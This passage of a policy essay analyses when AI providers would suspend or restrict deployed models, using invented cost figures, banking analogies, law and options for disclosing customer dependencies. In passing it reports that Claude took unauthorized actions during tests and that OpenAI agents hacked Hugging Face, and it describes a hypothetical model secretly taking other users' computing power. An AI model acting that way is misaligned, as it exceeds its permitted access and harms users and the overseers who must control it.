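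Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary pauses in 2026 affected work that customers did not yet depend on, and none took a model away from paying customers. In the first, Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, according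 to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

This pattern fits O'Brien and colleagues' worry, but it has another explanation. Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, with models deliberately run without their normal safeguards, so switching off its products would not have addressed them.

The pauses are also weak evidence of what a suspension would cost a provider. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after it announced the November delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or they may have liked something else in the announcement. Either way, delaying a future model does not interrupt current sales, while suspending a popular model would.

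Outsiders can't easily check a pause in training. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* to an online forum, one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of training and been due for a break. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". It is much easier to check that a provider has switched off a model it sells, because any customer can send the model a request. The customer still can't tell whether the provider would do the same next time.

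In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). He may well mean this general promise, but a hospital can't plan around it without knowing what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop, or whether stopping would include the models the hospital already uses.

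### A rule for suspending a model

A simple rule is to suspend a model if

p × H > C + w × E

where p is the probability that the model will cause serious harm if it stays available, H is the size of that harm, C is the provider's own cost, E is the external cost and w is the weight the provider gives to it. Dividing the right-hand side by H gives the threshold, the probability above which the provider would act. The table uses invented figures, with a harm of $10 billion and an own cost of $50 million.

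| Situation | External cost | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few fallbacks, full weight | $400 million | 1 | 4.5% |
| Good fallbacks, full weight | $100 million | 1 | 1.5% |
| Few fallbacks, a quarter of the weight | $400 million | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| Provider ignores the external cost | $400 million | 0 | 0.5% |

Disclosure could change both E and w. Suppose the provider has only a vague idea of its customers' losses and gives them a quarter of their true weight, so its threshold for shutting down is 1.5%. It then publishes a careful estimate of $400 million. Once hospitals and members of parliament start quoting that figure, the provider has to count the losses in full, and the threshold triples to 4.5%. If the estimate also prompts customers to arrange fallbacks that cut their losses to $100 million, the threshold returns to 1.5%. Disclosure therefore makes a shutdown easier only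 if w × E falls, which in this example requires customers to cut their losses by more than three quarters.

A lower threshold isn't always better. If the probability of harm is 2%, the expected harm is $200 million. A provider that ignored its customers would suspend the model, at a total cost of $450 million, and leave the world $250 million worse off. That is no success, however cautious the provider looks. With good fallbacks, the same suspension would cost $150 million and be worth doing. (Rivals would probably pick up some of the provider's lost sales, so the cost to society is a little lower in both cases.)

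The rule assumes that the provider cares about the whole $10 billion. But much of that harm might fall on people who aren't customers and can't complain in advance, whereas customers would complain about a suspension immediately. A provider that counted only a tenth of the harm but all of its customers' losses would not suspend the model until the probability of harm reached 45%. The rule also assumes that suspending the model prevents the harm. In June 2026, several other models found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. If attackers could switch to a rival model, and a suspension therefore prevented only 30% of the harm, the right threshold would be 15%. Good fallbacks would lower the threshold from 45% to 15% in the first case and from 15% to 5% in the second.

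A dependency map improves the estimate of E, the customers' losses, but p, the probability of danger, may be much harder to estimate. If experts' estimates of p run from 0.1% to 20%, a better figure for E won't resolve their disagreement. The map makes the most difference in intermediate cases, such as a 3% danger, where the decision depends on whether customers can switch to another service.

### Restrictions short of a shutdown

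O'Brien and colleagues list ways to limit a deployed model without switching it off. The provider can block some users or allow only approved ones. It can also cap the number of requests, filter dangerous answers, remove features such as internet access, or forbid high-stakes uses. A complete shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, perhaps along with earlier versions, or in the extreme case destroying it.

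The technology for such restrictions is largely available. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling models in use and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. But the ratings apply to a cooperative company and users without great skill or resources. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a company with the capabilities of a state, and a provider can't switch off a stolen copy.

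The next table compares three responses, using the same invented harm of $10 billion. The assumptions are that a filter prevents 60% of the harm, and that suspending everyone except approved critical users, such as hospitals, prevents 95% and costs half as much as a full suspension.

| Response | Total cost | Net gain if p = 3% | Net gain if p = 10% | Net gain if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous requests | $60 million | $120 million | $540 million | $2,940 million |
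| Suspend all but critical users | $225 million | $60 million | $725 million | $4,525 million |
| Suspend everyone | $450 million | −$150 million | $550 million | $4,550 million |

A full suspension is the best choice only when the danger is very likely. The second option is best over a wide range, but it requires a list of critical users, which the provider can't compile during an emergency. Supplying that list is probably the most practical use of a dependency map, and it doesn't require publishing anything. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep enough data on their customers to contact the safety-critical ones first.

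Exempting critical users from a shutdown has two drawbacks. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company decides against exemptions because attackers could break into the approved accounts. A hospital that is sure of an exemption also has less reason to maintain a fallback. One answer would be to make exemptions last only a few days, long enough for the hospital to switch to its fallback.

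O'Brien and colleagues also want providers and customers to agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, especially where an interruption could endanger people. Contracts would include these fallbacks and the provider's right to restrict the model. They also suggest exceptions to uptime promises so that a provider isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts already give them broad rights to suspend service and limit their liability, but don't include agreed fallbacks.

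An earlier version of the same model may be a poor fallback. In another of their scenarios, a model secretly takes computing power from other users, and the company keeps its earlier models off too until it knows whether they would do the same. A customer who planned to go back to the previous version would have no fallback during that time.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could pool the losses from withdrawing a model, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. If the pool covered $40 million of the provider's $50 million loss, the threshold would fall from 0.5% to 0.1% for a provider that ignored its customers' losses, but only from 4.5% to 4.1% for one that gave them full weight. Insuring the provider does little to reduce reluctance that comes from concern for its customers.

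### Why customers may not prepare

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why a promise can fail even when everybody knows it would be best to keep it. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, and says it won't pay for dams there. People know that once the houses exist, it will be sensible to protect them. So they build, and the government builds the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best to carry out when the time comes.

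In Kydland and Prescott's account, the government correctly weighs all the future consequences when it decides whether to build the dams. It leaves out only how people's expectations of that decision affected where they built, because by then the houses are already there. A provider that announces it will suspend dangerous models is in a similar position. If customers doubt the announcement, they build products with no fallback, which then makes a suspension too damaging.

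Customers' choices can also reinforce each other, as banks' choices do in Farhi and Tirole's *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012). In their model, a government will let a few reckless banks fail but not all of them, so each bank takes more risk when it expects the others to do so.

Suppose 1,000 identical firms depend on the model in the earlier example. A suspension costs each firm $400,000 without a fallback and $100,000 with one. A fallback costs each firm $10,000 a year. Each year there is a 10% chance of a warning that the model has a 3% probability of causing the $10 billion harm. After a warning, the expected harm is $300 million, and the provider suspends the model if the total cost of suspension is lower.

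| Firms with a fallback | Cost of suspending | Provider suspends after a warning? | Yearly value of a fallback to one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450 million | no | $0 |
| 400 | $330 million | no | $0 |
| 600 | $270 million | yes | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | $150 million | yes | $30,000 |

If firms expect fewer than half of the others to prepare, they don't expect a suspension, so none of them buys a fallback. If they expect most others to prepare, a fallback is well worth $10,000, so they all buy one. Either expectation turns out to be right. The second outcome costs society an average of $25 million a year, including the fallbacks, compared with $30 million of expected harm in the first.

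Publishing a dependency map could lead firms either to prepare for a suspension or to stop preparing. If the map showed that 700 firms had fallbacks, the rest would see that a suspension was likely and prepare for it. If it showed only 300, firms would see that a suspension would be too damaging for the provider to carry out, and some of the 300 might stop paying for their fallbacks. A provider that published the figures while few customers were prepared could make its promise to suspend the model less credible.

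This trap is weaker if fallbacks are useful for other reasons. A firm that could avoid losing more than $10,000 a year to ordinary outages by buying a second model should do so, whatever it thinks about suspensions. Providers and regulators may persuade more firms to buy fallbacks by telling them what outages cost them than by trying to convince them that a shutdown will happen.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2004), in *Too Many to Fail*, found a related problem in banking. When a few banks fail, the surviving ones can buy them, but when many fail together, the regulator's best option is to rescue some or all of them. This gives banks a reason to make the same investments, so that any failures happen together. Similarly, AI customers might choose the most popular model because they expect that nobody would dare to switch it off. Probably few firms think this way, since popular models also tend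 to be good, but the effect is the same if they all choose one model for its quality.

Acharya and Yorulmazer suggest that a regulator could reduce herding among banks by letting surviving banks buy failed ones cheaply, which rewards banks that stayed different from the rest. A version for AI would give firms with tested fallbacks priority access to rival providers' spare capacity during a suspension. This is an inference from banking, and nobody seems to have proposed it for AI.

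A binding rule is the usual remedy for time inconsistency. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, the public may treat promises as "cheap talk" unless a rule prevents policymakers from going back on them. But a rule requiring a provider to suspend its model after certain test results would apply even when the test was wrong. Kydland and Prescott's example suggests another remedy, forbidding building on the flood plain. For AI, this would mean requiring hospitals and power companies to have a tested fallback before they rely on a model for critical work, which would help even if nobody believed the provider's promise to suspend the model. O'Brien and colleagues propose something close to this when they call for mandatory fallbacks.

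### What bank resolution plans achieved

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required large banks to file resolution plans, often called living wills, which describe how the bank could fail without a public rescue. In the US, each plan has a public section and a confidential one. To write the plan, a bank has to work out which of its operations others depend on and how those would continue if it failed. A dependency map would provide similar information about an AI model.

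If the plans made it more credible that a bank would be allowed to fail, investors would be less sure of a rescue and should charge banks more for funding. *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2018) compared US banks that had to file plans with a weighted combination of similar banks that did not, and estimated that the requirement raised a bank's yearly cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points. The cost of deposits did not change noticeably, which makes sense because insurance already protects most depositors. Other rules for large banks changed in the same years, so the plans may not account for the whole increase.

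When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for the bank but instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with public guarantees. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan would have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. If both were sincere, the people who have to carry out a plan can judge it too dangerous even when reviewers find it workable.

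The evidence from banking is therefore mixed. The plans seem to have changed what investors expected, which a bare promise would not have done, but they didn't bind the authorities in a crisis. AI has no equivalent of a bank's borrowing costs, so it would be harder to tell whether a provider's plan had worked. The best available sign might be whether customers spend more on fallbacks after the provider publishes its plan.

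Alvarez and Barlevy (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Financial Contagion*, studied when regulators should force banks to reveal their positions if losses can spread from one bank to another. In their basic model, compulsory disclosure helps only when investors have stopped lending because they can't tell which banks are sound, and only if contagion is strong enough. Contagion matters because a bank's disclosure also helps investors judge the banks linked to it, a benefit the bank ignores when deciding whether to disclose. If investors would have lent anyway, compulsory disclosure can't help and may do harm.

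AI customers have a similar reason to disclose too little. A software firm that reveals its cloud host helps its customers notice when another of their suppliers uses the same host, but the firm gets little of the benefit and may look less reliable than its competitors. This argument for compulsory disclosure is strongest where many organizations share hidden suppliers, and weak for a firm whose failure would affect nobody else. Alvarez and Barlevy's model is about lending, so it can't show whether disclosure makes a provider more willing to shut down a service.

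### Shutdown powers in law

A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, and to describe when they would do so. In building this ability, developers would have had to consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure, but they would have had to find out for themselves who would be affected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the AI safety law California passed a year later, has no such shutdown requirement.

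The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it lets someone other than the provider start the process. Where necessary and appropriate, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. That count covers only direct users, so it would leave out the clinic in the earlier example, and it doesn't show which users could manage without the model.

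Amodei favors stronger powers in the US. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes him as calling for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He had earlier argued, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards. Blocking a release does almost no harm to dependents, because they have not started to use the model, but reversing one a year later could harm them as much as any suspension.

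Giving the decision to a government doesn't remove the credibility problem. A regulator that ignored the provider's own $50 million but counted the external cost in full would have a threshold of 4%, only slightly lower than the 4.5% of a provider that also counted the full external cost. Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example was itself about a government. A regulator would hear from the same hospitals as the provider, and it might also have to answer to their patients at an election.

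### Objections to disclosure

Attackers could use a published map as a target list. Someone who wanted to disrupt hospitals could look up the host or software firm that most of them share and attack it. Attackers already know that the big cloud hosts are important, so publishing that would give away little. The risk comes from naming the small, obscure suppliers that a good map is supposed to find. A supervisor could privately tell such a supplier and its customers about the dependency, and publish only the number of such suppliers it had found.

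Disclosure could also expose customers' trade secrets. A drug company may not want competitors to know how heavily it uses AI, and resellers have reason to guard their customer lists. Publishing only totals by sector would mostly solve this, provided each group is large enough. A total for hospitals in one region might cover only three hospitals, and people there would know which ones.

Dependency maps also go out of date, and an old map can be worse than none if people trust it. Suppose a provider exempts 500 critical users from a suspension, but a fifth of them have switched to other models since the last update. Those 100 exemptions are useless, and hospitals that have started using the model since then lose access. Firms could update their entries whenever they change models instead of once a year, but many would forget. A trial suspension would expose the errors more reliably than forms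 that firms fill in.

The most serious objection is that a provider could use the map to argue that it is indispensable. A provider fighting an order to suspend its model has a reason to exaggerate what the suspension would cost. If it persuaded a regulator that the external cost was $800 million when it was $400 million, the regulator's threshold would rise from 4% to 8%. Customers might also exaggerate to get an exemption.

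One safeguard is to collect the figures from dependents and outage records, not just the provider. Another is to attach duties to claims of dependence, so that exaggerating brings extra obligations. A provider that said hospitals could not manage without its model would have to help them arrange and test fallbacks, and a customer that asked for an exemption would have to show what it had done to prepare. The EU and Britain already impose extra duties on suppliers that financial firms can't easily replace, but applying this approach to shutdowns of AI models is an inference from those rules.

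Keeping the dependency figures secret wouldn't remove a provider's bargaining power. Its lobbyists can say that hospitals depend on its model whether or not anyone has measured that dependence, and without a map nobody can contradict them.

### Four forms of disclosure

The choice isn't simply between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares four arrangements and whether anyone has proposed them for AI.

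| Form | Who learns of the links | Main advantage | Main weakness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | everyone | anyone can look for common dependencies | helps attackers and competitors most | no named advocate; inferred |
| Confidential filing with a supervisor | the supervisor | can combine many firms' records | customers may never hear of the risk | in use for EU finance; wider use for AI inferred |
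| Public totals with shutdown drills | nobody new | customers discover their own weak points | drills interrupt real work | no named advocate; inferred |
| Disclosure by dependents | each firm's customers | the clinic learns what it relies on | firms often don't know their whole chain | partly in use for data protection; wider use inferred |

O'Brien and colleagues advocate some parts of this approach. They want companies to keep records of who has access to a model and how, share response plans with governments and other developers, and agree on fallbacks with customers. None of these measures amounts to publishing a dependency map. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list both supply chain mapping and restrictions on deployed models as open problems. They call for research and deliberately take no position on whether particular measures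 are desirable.

Full publication of dependency maps is the hardest option to defend. It would help researchers, but most of the benefit comes from telling each organization about its own suppliers, which doesn't require telling everyone else. A confidential filing protects secrets, but it reduces the harm from a shutdown only if the supervisor warns people or makes them prepare. If dependents disclose what they rely on, the information can reach a clinic, but the clinic's software firm may not know that its second model runs on the same host as its first.

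Shutdown drills add the most credibility, because a provider that regularly switches off a model for an hour shows that it can, and gives its customers a reason to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training a company's staff to carry out its response plan. Drills that interrupt customers' real work would go much further than that recommendation.

Drills could be worth their cost. Suppose four one-hour drills a year cost customers $4 million in total, and lead them to fix enough problems to cut the external cost of a real suspension from $400 million to $100 million. The drills then pay for themselves if the chance of a real suspension is above about 1.3% a year, without counting their benefit in ordinary outages. They would have to exempt uses where an hour's interruption could hurt someone, until those users had a fallback that worked in a simulation.

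Drills can also mislead. If the provider announces the hour in advance, firms will schedule their work around it and seem better prepared than they are. An hour is too short to reveal problems that appear on the third day, such as exhausted staff or a growing backlog. And if the provider switches off 5% of its customers at a time, rivals will easily absorb their requests. To work out whether rivals could absorb all customers' requests at once, the supervisor would still need figures on the rivals' spare capacity as well as the provider's map.
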